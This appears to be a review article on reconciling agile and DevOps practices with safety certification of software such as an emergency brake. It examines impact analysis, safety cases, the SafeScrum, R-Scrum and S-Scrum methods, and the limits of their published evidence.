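# Continuous assurance in agile and DevOps development of safety-critical software

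## What certification requires and why frequent releases strain it

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, or badly damage property or the environment. It controls car brakes, aircraft, railway signals and infusion pumps. Before a product with such software enters service, an independent body commonly has to certify that the product, or the process used to develop it, meets a safety standard or rule. This certification usually applies to one fixed version of the software.

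Teams now release new versions of most other software every few weeks, or every few hours. Companies that build cars, trains and factory machinery would like to do the same, partly to sell new features sooner and partly because a security hole stays open while its patch waits months for a certificate. Continuous assurance is the attempt to make frequent releases compatible with certification by keeping the safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) valid for every version, instead of rebuilding it before each major release. The research is fairly young. Kasauli, Knauss and colleagues (2018), in *Safety-Critical Systems and Agile Development*, searched for studies from 2001 onward that applied agile methods, which develop software in short cycles, to safety-critical systems. The oldest of the 34 papers they kept dates from 2006,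 and 14 appeared in 2016 and 2017.

### From hazard to certificate

SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians, is a convenient example because Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code and a complete safety case for its machine-learning part in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. A radar detects objects ahead, a neural network uses the camera image to classify them as pedestrians or not, and the software brakes for pedestrians.

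The work starts with hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm and for their causes. SMIRK has two main hazards. It can miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It can also brake hard for no reason ("ghost braking"), which can be fatal too, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. Car makers grade each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it, then set a safety goal for it. A goal that covers several hazards takes the strictest grade among them, as *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) explains.

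Engineers next turn the goals into testable requirements. SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" became a requirement to recognise pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds, and the "only if" became a requirement to reject camera input that does not resemble the training data. More detailed requirements set numerical targets: 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres, no more than 7% missed within 50 metres, and a position correct to within 50 centimetres. Deciding what is good enough is partly a social judgement. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) takes up a worked example from a car safety standard, in which ghost braking is acceptable if it is no more likely than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause.

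Engineers then assign each requirement to a component during design, and test both the components and the whole system. In a real car project, the requirements pass through several layers, from a description of the function to a technical concept to software and hardware, with a new safety analysis along the way. In *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, a review of the automotive literature, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) stress that engineers must record the links between these layers. With this traceability, anyone should be able to start from a requirement and find the design, code, tests and safety claims that belong to it.

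The safety case gathers all of this into an argument. The method that Borg and colleagues followed for SMIRK calls for 34 separate pieces of evidence and documentation, even though SMIRK is a brake meant to work only on a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. For a commercial product, an assessor then judges whether the evidence supports the claims. The strictest degree of independence requires the assessor to belong to a different organisation from the developers.

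Three standards come up again and again:

- IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronic systems and the parent of many industry-specific ones. Its second edition, IEC (2010), sets out a lifecycle from first concept to decommissioning and grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest.
- ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its grades run from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest.
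- DO-178C governs software in aircraft. Its levels run the other way, from A, the strictest, to E.

The level determines how much checking and evidence a piece of software needs. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm done by a system that is working as designed, such as a brake that engages because a traffic cone in its camera image is misclassified as a child.

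### Scrum, DevOps and three kinds of "continuous"

Scrum is the best-known agile method. *Scaling Agile Methods to Regulated Environments*, a 2013 case study by Fitzgerald, Stol and colleagues, describes its routine. A product owner keeps a ranked list of work to be done. The team takes some of this work into a sprint, a fixed period, usually two to four weeks, that ends in working software. During the sprint the team meets briefly every day. At the end it shows the result to the people who asked for it and discusses how to work better next time. Variants such as R-Scrum and SafeScrum add steps and roles for safety standards.

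DevOps joins development to operation, so that an organisation releases often and feeds what it learns from use into the next version. It depends on a delivery pipeline, the automated sequence that builds, tests and releases software after each change. Three terms describe how far the automation goes:

- With continuous integration, developers merge their changes into the shared code at least daily, and the pipeline builds and tests the result.
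- With continuous delivery, every version that passes is fit for release, and a person decides whether to release it.
- With continuous deployment nobody decides. Whatever passes goes to users.

For the brake, continuous delivery would mean that after every change the company has a version, complete with its safety case, that it could legally and safely put in cars. This is much harder than producing code that compiles and passes its tests. Safety papers do not always distinguish the terms. Zeller (2021), in *Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps*, uses "continuous delivery" for a pipeline that runs into production. *Embedded DevOps* (2025), a survey of 20 works on software built into devices, found continuous integration increasingly feasible but continuous delivery still rare. It attributed this to physical hardware, certification requirements and immature test automation.

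### One changed line

Suppose a SMIRK developer thinks the system brakes too late and raises the threshold from four seconds to five. In ordinary software, the developer could edit the line, run the tests and merge the change in a few minutes.

Under a safety standard, a developer making a change must first do an impact analysis, which identifies the requirements, hazards, tests and safety claims that the change affects. Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, quote the IEC 61508 rule that the analysis must determine the affected software modules and the earlier lifecycle activities to repeat. At the company they studied, developers fill in a twelve-question form before they commit the code. The questions include whether the problem is safety-critical, what integrity level each modified file has, which documents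 need editing and which tests need rerunning.

A car at 70 km/h covers about 78 metres in four seconds and about 97 in five, but SMIRK's accuracy requirement reaches only to 80 metres. With a five-second threshold, the software would use the neural network to identify pedestrians at distances for which no accuracy is specified. The developers would have to rewrite the requirement that mentions four seconds and redo the braking-distance calculation that justified it. The traceability table links that requirement to 18 of the 19 requirements on training and test data, so they would also have to check whether the images still suffice. They would need to reassess ghost braking, since a brake that considers more distant objects has more chances to be wrong. They would also have to rerun the simulator tests and correct the safety case wherever it relies on the old threshold.

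Another line, say the wording of a log message, might touch none of this. But the engineer only knows that after doing the analysis.

A pipeline can run ordinary unit and integration tests by itself, but published accounts describe much of the other work as manual. Zeller, who works at Siemens, reported in 2021 that engineers typically kept the hazard analysis in spreadsheets. Experts traced the causes and effects of failures by hand, and usually also devised the tests that provoke a fault to see whether the system catches it. The safety case was a set of documents, and people checked its consistency with the release mostly by reading it. Researchers have since built prototypes that automate parts of this work, but descriptions of everyday practice have not changed much. Cassel, Beckman and colleagues, in *DevOps Safety*, a 2024 position paper with authors from the truck maker Scania and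 several suppliers, still call much of the analysis manual, including finding out what a change affects. Cârlan, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Safety Factories*, describe safety experts who keep overlapping content in separate tools consistent by hand. All three papers argue for automating the work, and some of their authors build tools for it, so they are better read as insiders' accounts than as measurements.

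The 2016 interviews by Borg and colleagues suggest that engineers have more trouble working out how a change affects requirements, specifications and test cases than how it affects the code. One engineer could not tell whether his own answers on the form were right: "I cannot evaluate it. I am the judge."

### Producing evidence and judging it

In a safety-critical release, the developers spend part of the time producing evidence, and an outside assessor spends the rest judging it. The literature has rough figures for the developers' part.

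The company in those interviews makes industrial control systems certified to SIL 2, with more than a million lines of code. Each engineer spent an estimated 50 to 100 hours a year on impact analysis. The 14 interviewees' estimates of the average time per analysis ranged from five minutes to two days, partly because they found it hard to separate the analysis from the work of understanding the bug. Updating the safety case takes longer. Munk and Schweizer estimate that it can take up to two weeks for a single bug fix, and longer for a new feature, according to a review by Nouri and colleagues. The same review reports that AutoX, a self-driving car company, credited simulation and test rigs with letting it update its software within two days. These two figures come from different organisations and measure different things, but they are consistent with testing having sped up while updating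 the safety case has not.

There is much less evidence about how long assessors take. Nouri and colleagues say that assessment normally starts when the other activities are complete or nearly so, and that developers then wait a long time for feedback, but they do not say how long. In railways and aerospace, according to Cârlan and colleagues, every software release needs an independent assessment first, so the wait recurs each time. The closest evidence on duration comes from security. *SoK* (2026), a study of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products, describes evaluations that last months, so a company with weekly releases receives a certificate for a build it has long since replaced. Security evaluators look for different things from safety assessors, so the comparison is limited. Cassel and colleagues predict lead times of many months at best,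 and years at worst, if companies simply combine DevOps with existing safety methods, but they do not separate the assessors' time from the developers'.

Automation mainly reduces the developers' share of the work. A pipeline that updated the safety case overnight would remove Munk and Schweizer's two weeks but would not shorten the assessor's queue. It might even lengthen the queue, because a company that goes from one release a year to 26 gives the assessor 26 safety cases to review, unless the assessor can reuse earlier judgements or assess something other than each version. Fitzgerald and colleagues noted in 2013 that frequent delivery in a regulated company implies more frequent rounds of formal review and approval, which are a major undertaking for several departments.

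### Where the two ways of working collide

Kasauli and colleagues counted the difficulties raised in the 34 papers they reviewed. Heavy documentation and upfront planning were the most common, each appearing in nine papers. Six papers included the complaint that safety standards encourage a waterfall mindset, the habit of finishing each phase of a project before starting the next. A lack of trust in agile methods came up in five papers, and a clash between flexibility and safety in four. These counts show how often researchers mentioned a problem, which is a poor guide to how serious it is.

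The conflict over planning goes back to the Agile Manifesto of 2001, which values "responding to change over following a plan". Safety standards call for engineers to look for hazards early, before much of the design exists, because a hazard found late can force a redesign. An agile team puts off detailed requirements until the sprint that needs them, and then has to judge under time pressure whether a new requirement creates a hazard that the original analysis did not consider. According to several papers in the mapping study, however, a team that integrates hardware and software from the first weeks finds faulty requirements sooner than one that relies on final testing.

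The manifesto also places "working software over comprehensive documentation", but companies in regulated industries use documents to prove what they did. According to Ribeiro, Zenha-Rela and Silva (2025), in *From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations*, the main burden, at least for aircraft software, is linking the records of who did what, when, and to which file, from the system requirement down to the test result, rather than writing the content. Companies mostly assemble these links by hand in very large spreadsheets at the end of the project. If they had to certify a release every three weeks, they would have to repeat this work each time.

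A more stubborn difficulty, and probably the one that tools will help with least, is that safety is a property of the whole system, while agile teams divide their work into features. Borg and colleagues expected SMIRK to share sensors and actuators with other driver aids, such as lane keeping, but left the question of how they would coexist out of the first release. Developers of a production car have to answer it. A team improving lane keeping can delay a radar reading that the brake depends on, even without changing the brake's code. For this reason, Nouri and colleagues hold that each feature release requires analysing the effect on the entire vehicle, including hardware, even when only software has changed. This analysis can take a lot of work even for a small feature.

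A smaller conflict is that many standards forbid the same person from both writing and reviewing a document or piece of code, whereas agile teams like members to take on whatever needs doing.

The standards themselves do not require all of this. DO-178C does not prescribe a development model (Ribeiro and colleagues). The IEC 61508 rule on impact analysis assumes that developers will go back and repeat earlier activities, and the same holds for ISO 26262. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) report from experience that car companies widely leave the safety argument until the end, and that people in the field read the standard's stages as a one-way sequence. They acknowledge in a footnote that the standard in principle lets developers revisit earlier activities where necessary. They also criticize the habit for a reason unrelated to speed, which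 is that an argument written last tends to form around whatever evidence already exists.

So part of the conflict comes from custom, which can change without a new edition of the standard, though assessors would have to change along with developers. At a workshop that Kasauli and colleagues held with six large Swedish companies, participants listed assessors with a waterfall mindset among their problems. The rest of the conflict comes from the safety standards themselves, which require an impact analysis after every change. Whatever the result, developers have to make the safety case valid again before they release.

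## Case reports of Scrum adapted to regulated development

Steghöfer, Knauss and colleagues (2019) report in *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* that two versions of Scrum cover the whole development of safety-critical software. Norwegian researchers designed SafeScrum by going through IEC 61508 and identifying what would have to change in Scrum to satisfy it. R-Scrum began at QUMAS, an Irish software firm that adapted Scrum to the regulations it worked under, and researchers then described the result. R-Scrum's use in practice is therefore reported more fully, although SafeScrum is more closely tied to safety standards.

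### How SafeScrum works

SafeScrum began in 2011, when a group of safety experts met an agile expert, according to SINTEF's *SafeScrum*. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, developed the method with the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen (2012) gave an early full description in *The application of Safe Scrum to IEC 61508 certifiable software*. They expected that making Scrum work for safety-critical systems would be easier than getting the product certified afterwards, so they began with IEC 61508.

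Three people, one of them a certified assessor, checked whether a team using ordinary Scrum would meet each requirement in Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software. They saw no difficulty with 323 of the 372 requirements, counting bullet points. The other 49 either clashed with Scrum or needed discussion.

Their remedy was to use Scrum for less of the project. Before the first sprint, engineers complete the first four phases of the IEC 61508 lifecycle: concept, overall scope definition, hazard and risk analysis, and overall safety requirements. They also decide the safety integrity level. High-level planning, system design, operation and any modifications after release also stay outside the sprints. If SMIRK's developers had used SafeScrum, they would have analysed missed pedestrians and ghost braking before planning any sprints. S-Scrum, a later variant, brings hazard analysis into the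 sprints.

The resulting requirements go into two backlogs, one for functions and one for safety. Stålhane and colleagues had observed that safety requirements stay fairly stable during a project, while functional requirements can change a lot. With separate lists, the customer can reorder the functions without disturbing the safety requirements. Cross-references between the lists show which safety requirements each function affects. For example, "warn the driver before braking" would go in SMIRK's functional backlog, with a reference to the safety items on braking time.

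A sprint commonly lasts 30 days. The team selects the top items from the functional backlog, along with the safety items these items refer to. Developers work test-first, writing an automated test for a piece of code before the code itself and extending the test as the code grows. Recording the trace links between code and backlog items is a separate activity in every sprint, so nobody has to reconstruct them at the end of the project.

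At the end of the sprint, the team demonstrates what it has built and validates it twice, once against the functional requirements and once for reliability, availability, maintainability and safety (RAMS). An independent safety validator may take part in this validation and should attend the sprint retrospective. If the team is unsure what the standard requires, it asks the assessor straight away. The validation can lead to new safety requirements, which engineers handle outside the sprint before they reach the backlog.

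A final RAMS validation of the whole system follows the last sprint. In 2012, Stålhane and colleagues predicted that this validation would be smaller than usual because the team would already have validated most of the system piece by piece, and that certification would therefore take less time and money.

With the work divided in this way, 15 of the 372 requirements still called for some flexibility from the team and the assessor. Seven concerned documentation and proof of conformance, four design, three planning and one traceability. The drop from 49 to 15 is less impressive than it looks. Some requirements turned out to be harmless on closer discussion, but several others dropped out because the work was given to people outside the Scrum team, and it still has to be done before the product can be certified.

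The authors thought that the conflict over design was mostly with agile purists. They cited a 2009 survey with 280 respondents in which 70% of agile projects did some high-level architecture modelling at the start. Documentation was harder because the solution depended on what an assessor would accept. They proposed documenting a test session by filing a snapshot of the whiteboard from the planning meeting, a printout of the test cases and the log of the results. Auditors for ISO 9001, a general quality-management standard, had already accepted whiteboard snapshots with a list of who was present. At least some IEC 61508 assessors said they would do the same.

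Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues classified 11 documentation issues in *Scrum, documentation and the IEC 61508-3:2010 software standard*. They found five acceptable, one unacceptable and five in need of further study.

*Agile practices when developing safety systems* (Myklebust, Lyngby and Stålhane, 2018) evaluates 50 agile practices and describes safety adaptations for 31 of them. In the daily meeting, for instance, developers usually say what they finished yesterday, what they plan for today and what is in their way. In SafeScrum, they also say whether the finished work affects safety. If someone answers yes, the people with the right knowledge stay after the meeting to resolve the issue. If they can't, they call in a safety expert, and if that fails too, the assessor. An answer of "I don't know" also gets a follow-up, usually from the manager responsible for safety.

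Other adaptations deal with the rule that nobody may check their own code. Test-first development seems to break this rule, since developers write their own tests. In SafeScrum, independent testers have to write at least some of the tests, and they meet with the developers to decide who writes which. The testers belong to an "alongside engineering team", which also updates the safety case and the log of known hazards. Developers can fill some of this team's roles. The term "unit testing" also caused confusion, because some assessors took it to mean testing a functional unit of the product, whereas developers meant testing a single function or method in the code.

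SafeScrum is mainly a way to build one certifiable version in small steps, and is not meant to yield a certified release every month. The 2012 design has one final validation, after all the sprints. In 2018 Myklebust and colleagues maintained that teams can produce shippable safety-critical code, but less often than teams that write ordinary software. They also preferred "stepwise" to continuous integration. A few sprints may pass before the team assembles a testable system, because somebody may have to finalise the safety case and involve the assessor. Building in small steps could make the certificate cheaper and reduce surprises. But a company that wants more certified releases per year also needs the final validation and outside assessment to become much shorter, and SafeScrum includes only an expectation that they will.

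### SafeScrum in companies

Stålhane and colleagues acknowledged that their 2012 comparison was theoretical, and called for one or more companies to try the method together with safety assessors. *Safety standards and Scrum* (Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen, 2013) extended the comparison to further standards. This made the method look more widely applicable, but the comparison was still theoretical.

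According to SINTEF, several certification bodies that had discussed SafeScrum with the researchers said in 2015 that they would accept the approach. The IEC 61508 committee also accepted agile development that year, although a few members had opposed it at the first two meetings where the researchers presented it. SINTEF credits these discussions with additions to the next edition of the standard, including requirements on regression tests (rerunning old tests to check that a change has broken nothing) and a mention of incremental development. This is progress on what the researchers had considered the main obstacle, but the certification bodies' agreement is only in principle and does not certify any system developed with SafeScrum.

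In *Scrum and IEC 60880*, Stålhane, Katta and Myklebust (2013) named two organisations that already used Scrum for safety-critical development: Autronica, which makes fire and gas detectors, and Avinor, which runs Norwegian air traffic control. Autronica Fire and Security's *Safety Manual AutroSafe System* describes an integrated fire and gas detection system with an IEC 61508 certificate at SIL 2. These sources do not establish that Autronica developed the certified version with Scrum, let alone with SafeScrum's additions, so the case is worth investigating but should not be counted as a certified SafeScrum project.

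*Quality assurance in scrum applied to safety critical software* (2016) describes a better documented case, in which Scrum's usual quality assurance proved insufficient for IEC 61508. Scrum has no separate quality assurance role, since the team is supposed to look after quality itself through daily meetings and a review at the end of each sprint. The researchers, who were working with an industrial team, analysed the standard again, consulted an independent assessor and worked out with the team which extra tasks were needed. They then added a quality assurance role inside the team. This is probably the most useful of the SafeScrum case reports, because it shows how a team's attempt to work this way exposed a gap left by the 2012 comparison and led to a change in the design.

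A second correction concerned the safety case. Around 2018, SINTEF's researchers learned that manufacturers in some projects issued it up to six months after writing the last line of code. SINTEF does not identify the projects, so it is unclear how many followed SafeScrum. Such a delay prevents frequent releases even if a team finishes a sprint every month, because the product cannot enter service without the safety case. The researchers responded with a book on what they call the agile safety case, and concluded that a new project needs an agile mindset from its first day.

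Other accounts are thinner:

- Hanssen, Kulbrandstad and Haugset (2015), in *Introducing SafeScrum*, wrote two pages on experience with the method in industry.
- ICT Group, a technology company, published a promotional article about SafeScrum at InTraffic. An agile coach there credits the fourth daily question with making safety part of the team's habits, and the article also mentions a safety manager, extra tests in each sprint and an audit by the inspection body TÜV.
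- Albrektsen, in *Agile embedded development under regulatory constraints*, a conference talk, presented a wireless gas detector certified to SIL 2 that a team had developed with agile methods.

These accounts make it plausible that developers of certified products can work in sprints. The published summaries give no figures for release time, cost or the number of faults that reached users, and there is no similar project run in the old way to compare them with. According to its publisher's description, the 2018 SafeScrum book, which Stålhane and Myklebust wrote with Geir Hanssen, is based on discussions with assessment organisations and researchers and on the authors' own experience and ideas, and includes selected examples from industry.

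Outsiders disagree about how well the case reports support SafeScrum. Steghöfer and colleagues wrote that case studies demonstrate its "application and efficacy". *Introducing agile practices into development processes of safety critical software* considered its practices well justified but its safety assurance still a work in progress. The second judgement fits the evidence better, because the case reports show application but not efficacy. Showing efficacy would require measurements that indicate what would have happened without SafeScrum.

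SINTEF's later work extends beyond a product's first certification. *The Agile RAMSS lifecycle for the future* (2019) covers every phase of a product's life, including changes and patches made during operation. It adds a second S, for security, to RAMS because industrial control systems increasingly communicate over insecure networks, and manufacturers therefore have to fix security holes in products that are already running. In some industries, they then have to update the safety case and its evidence as well as the software. The proposed lifecycle combines a risk-based approach with a fast-track form of SafeScrum and with DevOps. This is much closer to continuous assurance than the 2012 design, which left modifications outside the sprints, but the paper does not report any patches that manufacturers certified faster by using the lifecycle.

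### R-Scrum at QUMAS

QUMAS, based in Cork, sold software that drug companies and other life-science firms use to manage documents, quality records and submissions to regulators. It had used a waterfall process since its founding in 1994 and, by its own account, new products took too long to reach the market and each release involved a large overhead. Over about two years it adopted Scrum and added to it.

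Fitzgerald and colleagues studied the outcome in six workshops at QUMAS over 15 months. Each workshop lasted two to three hours and involved two to four people. They interviewed staff from the chief executive down to developers, watched demonstrations, and had full access to the development documents and tools. Afterwards they sent drafts of their report to key people at QUMAS for checking. They called the process R-Scrum, for regulated Scrum.

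Sprints at QUMAS lasted three weeks. When a developer finished a task, a colleague did a "dev check" to confirm that the design page was up to date, that the code followed the coding standard and that the unit tests had run. Quality assurance staff independent of the developers audited each sprint within three days of its end, typically in half a day. They looked for departures from the written procedure, missing trace links and tasks that nobody had properly closed. Their findings went into a non-conformance report, with a root cause analysis, and then into the backlog for a later sprint.

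Under waterfall, quality staff reviewed individual documents as they appeared but audited releases no more than about once a year. Fitzgerald and colleagues use the term "continuous compliance" for the new routine, in which someone independent confirms at the end of every sprint that the work conforms to the required procedure. For the vice president in charge of quality, the main benefit was that the final release held no surprises, because the auditors had already seen everything in it.

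This may not have reduced the total amount of auditing by much. Three-week sprints mean about 17 audits a year, which take eight to nine days in total at half a day each. The final check under the old process could take weeks, according to the University of Limerick's *Improved Software development methods driving industry competitiveness*, a brief on the impact of the research. The delay before a problem comes to light clearly fell, from as much as a year to about three weeks. A developer who forgot to link a piece of code to its requirement will usually still remember the code three weeks later.

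Continuous compliance is also narrower than continuous assurance. A QUMAS sprint passed its audit if the team had followed the procedure and could prove it. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe no hazard analysis and no safety case that the team had to keep valid. Their literature review cites an argument that developers of safety-critical systems must demonstrate that the product meets its safety requirements, in addition to complying with a process.

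The second idea to come out of QUMAS is living traceability, in which connected tools created the trace links as developers worked. When a developer checked in code for a task, the tools linked the code to the task, and the dev check caught any code without a link. Anyone could follow the chain from an original requirement through the planned work, the design and the source code to the code reviews, builds, tests and bug fixes. The tools could also show which build had fixed which bug. They checked for new code every four hours and built the product if there was any. A typical build ran more than a thousand unit tests in 40 to 60 minutes.

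This is probably the QUMAS practice that transfers best to safety-critical work. It addresses the previous section's complaint that aircraft software companies assemble the links by hand at the end of the project. Quality staff at QUMAS also found it easier to assess how a change affected functions they had already verified, although the study has no figures for this. The links establish that a developer wrote certain code for a certain task and that certain tests ran, but not that the code does what the requirement intended or that the requirement was right for the hazard. QUMAS's tools had no hazards to link to, and other groups built the prototypes that rebuild safety analyses in the pipeline from system models.

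### What QUMAS gained

The most concrete result is that outside audits of QUMAS, which used to take two days, now took less than one and often ended with no open issues. The University of Limerick later put the new duration at "only a few hours". The product manager and the test manager, whose presence had been considered essential, no longer had to attend. QUMAS underwent these audits about once a month, many of them by customers, since drug companies have to check their software suppliers.

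Managers at QUMAS also reported that several customers bought a new product before its formal release because they had seen working features. The company believed that it could deliver a customer's request in five or six weeks. However, some managers felt that planning had become short-sighted, because the backlog tended to cover only the next two releases. Developers had to learn to write requirements at the right level of detail, and the Scrum Master gave "the product shall be scalable" as an example of a poor requirement. Quality staff had to audit every three weeks, and management considered their full support essential.

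The vice president for development said that QUMAS could "theoretically release after every sprint". In practice, the company ran a hardening sprint before each release, an additional period in which staff brought together the user documentation, the download site and the marketing material, and made sure that the product met the regulations. Quality assurance would not approve a release with any open issue. The output of an ordinary sprint was therefore not quite ready for customers, and QUMAS fell somewhat short of continuous delivery as defined earlier. Fitzgerald and colleagues do not report how often the company released before and after the change. Some customers might not have welcomed more frequent releases anyway, because they validate the software themselves. Although QUMAS let them reuse its test results, a new version every three weeks would presumably have meant a lot of extra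 work for them.

QUMAS changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from Scrum. It replaced a waterfall process with sprints, a yearly release audit with one per sprint, and a collection of separate tools with an integrated set. Customers who audited the company attributed the time they saved to the automated tracing. A company that kept its waterfall process but bought the same tools might have shortened its audits just as much. Fitzgerald and colleagues say they do not seek to establish any causal relationship and therefore do not discuss threats to causal conclusions. Yet their summary of the findings lists ways the agile process "enhanced" quality, which is a causal claim.

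Shorter audits are also hard to interpret, because auditors may be finding the same records faster or may be less inquisitive when records are tidy. Distinguishing these explanations would require data on how many faults customers found after release, but the study doesn't compare defects or harm before and after the change. The audit times also appear to come from managers' memories, and the study includes no table of individual audits.

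Two of the paper's four authors worked at QUMAS. This gave the study an inside view that outsiders would have struggled to get, but it also gave those two authors an interest in the result. According to the university's brief, the publication helped to establish the company's developers as experts, which mattered for keeping jobs in Ireland after two acquisitions within a year. The brief also says that the researchers created R-Scrum, but the 2013 paper labels and describes a process that QUMAS had built for itself. Steghöfer and colleagues, too, read it as a collection of practices that had proved worthwhile at the company. The 2013 version is more likely to be right, because a university has good reason to emphasise its own part in a document about its impact.

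QUMAS differs most from a car brake project in its product, which was document management software. QUMAS did have to satisfy serious rules, including the American drug regulator's requirements for electronic records and signatures. On safety and security, the study describes password expiry, electronic signatures, audit trails, a four-level scale for ranking bugs from critical to cosmetic, and a habit of tackling technically risky work early. These precautions are sensible for a records system, but none of them requires the team to ask how the software could injure someone, and most of SMIRK's requirements came from that question. QUMAS also had no hardware to integrate and no neighbouring component that could delay a radar reading.

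Fitzgerald and colleagues argued that the anticipated objection to studying only one company misunderstands generalisation, because a survey generalises statistically from a sample to a population, whereas a case study contributes to theory. They intended theirs as a "revelatory" case, a close look at something researchers had rarely been able to observe, and valued rich description over generalisability. At the time, a review of agile methods in regulated settings had found 14 peer-reviewed papers, only four of them empirical.

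This is a good defence of doing the study. Some agile advocates had themselves doubted that their methods suited critical systems, and the QUMAS case shows that regulation as such does not rule out Scrum, because a single counterexample refutes a claim of impossibility. The defence does not support the paper's broader conclusion, that agile methods are "highly suitable" for regulated environments when suitably tailored and supported by tools. That claim covers many companies and needs evidence from more than one. The paper called for more research and reported that the researchers had begun case studies in other regulated fields. Six years later, Steghöfer and colleagues knew of no study that had validated R-Scrum outside QUMAS.

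### More than one team

SafeScrum and R-Scrum also share a limit on scale. Steghöfer and colleagues found that both assume a single team controls the whole development of the product. Neither explains how to divide safety work among several teams, and a car maker has dozens of teams plus suppliers. Both also treat the entire product as safety-critical, so a team would apply the same procedures to the radio's volume control as to the brakes. QUMAS automated its trace links, but neither method explains how to automate the proof of compliance in a complex pipeline.

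To find out what this means in practice, the researchers presented the two methods to three experienced practitioners, two from car makers and one from a medical device company. Three people cannot represent an industry, but they described specific difficulties. One was producing a baseline, a consistent snapshot of every relevant document and file at a given moment, which an auditor may ask to see. At QUMAS the connected tools could supply an up-to-date picture on demand, but in a car company, teams at different sites keep the files in different systems and change them at different times, so it is difficult to tell which versions belong together.

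Another difficulty was deciding who may change the safety case. Because safety concerns the whole vehicle, companies often leave changes to a central group, which becomes a bottleneck. Teams are also unsure which changes need a formal change request, and tend to file too many as a precaution. The obvious solution is to split the safety case into modules, so that each team can update its own. Researchers had proposed several ways to do this, but none of the three practitioners' companies used them. Steghöfer and colleagues suspect that the proposals depend too much on a particular architecture or set of tools.

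The group also asked how large a change, or how many small ones, should trigger a new safety argument. A company would still have to decide this even if better tools let it update only the affected part of its safety case after each change, and neither SafeScrum nor R-Scrum has a rule for it.

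## Experiments and reviews of agile safety methods

The companies that reported on SafeScrum and R-Scrum had no similar project to compare theirs with. Researchers at the University of Stuttgart tried to provide comparisons by having students build and test small safety-related systems. They started from a gap in SafeScrum, where engineers do most of the hazard analysis before the first sprint even though the design keeps changing afterward.

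### Hazard analysis without a finished design

Two older methods of hazard analysis deal with component failures. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each component can fail and work out how each failure would affect the whole system. In fault tree analysis, they start with a dangerous event and work back to its possible causes. Wang and Wagner (2018) point out in *Combining STPA and BDD for Safety Analysis and Verification in Agile Development* that both methods need a detailed and stable architecture. An agile team does not have one in its early sprints.

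System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson introduced in 2012, looks for unsafe control actions. A control action is a command from one part of a system to another, such as an order to brake. Leveson argued that accidents in complex systems rarely come from the failure of a single component and more often come from interactions between components, human error in complicated decisions and the way an organisation manages its work. An analyst can begin with only a rough diagram of what controls what, so the analysis can start while the design is still open and help to shape it.

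The analysis has two main steps. The analyst first asks when each control action would be dangerous. For SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian brake, it would be dangerous not to brake for a pedestrian, to brake on an empty road, to brake too late or to release the brake too soon. Each unsafe control action yields a safety requirement, for example that the system must not brake when the road ahead is clear. The analyst then looks for scenarios that could lead to the unsafe action. In one scenario, a new lane-keeping feature delays the radar reading, so the brake acts on an old distance. No component has failed, so an engineer who considers only component failures could easily miss this scenario.

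According to Nouri and colleagues, engineers carry out STPA, fault tree analysis and failure mode analysis separately. The results can contradict each other, and they go out of date when the system changes. Even a team that starts its analysis early therefore has to revisit it for every version to keep the safety case valid.

### S-Scrum in a student project

S-Scrum puts STPA inside the sprints. *An Exploratory Study on Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems* (Wang, Ramadani and Wagner, 2017) describes its first trial. The method keeps SafeScrum's early lifecycle phases, separate safety backlog, test-first development and safety expert. STPA guides the design during each sprint, replaces SafeScrum's RAMS validation at the end of the sprint, and replaces the final validation after the last sprint. This is a substantial change, because hazard analysis identifies what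 could go wrong, while validation checks that the product meets its requirements. The researchers did not examine whether S-Scrum still conforms to IEC 61508.

Starting in March 2016, fourteen students spent a year developing a "Smart Home" with a coffee machine, a light alarm, a smoke alarm, a door opener and a self-parking vehicle. The plan allowed 400 working hours per student. They worked in 13 three-week sprints: five with ordinary Scrum, four with S-Scrum and four with a version the researchers revised after the students' complaints.

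In sprint 6, two rounds of STPA identified six software hazards and led to 15 safety requirements, 14 of which the team accepted. Sprint 7 yielded ten hazards and 24 requirements, of which the team accepted 23. Every requirement traced back to a hazard. Wang and colleagues conclude that S-Scrum helps to ensure the safety of each release. Yet the students mitigated only three of the six hazards in sprint 6 and six of the ten in sprint 7. On these figures, a release at the end of either sprint would have contained known, unmitigated hazards.

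Thirteen students also filled in a questionnaire on 15 aspects of agility. S-Scrum scored slightly worse than ordinary Scrum on most of them and very badly on one, the timing of planning. Interviews with five developers and the Scrum Master helped explain this. Safety requirements arrived too late to influence design and testing, and some developers cared more about functions. The safety expert worked in a different room at different hours. The team had no clear criterion for deciding when it had met a safety requirement.

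The researchers responded by splitting the expert's job between an external expert and a member of the team, who met weekly. They added a planning meeting about a week before each sprint and a fixed format for the completion criteria of safety requirements. They report that safety improved with these changes, but the comparison is weak. In sprint 10, while the new internal expert was learning STPA, the team did only one round of it and recorded fewer safety requirements than in sprint 7. In sprint 11 it did two rounds and the numbers rose. The counts therefore depend partly on how often the team did the analysis, and they could also rise because new features brought new hazards.

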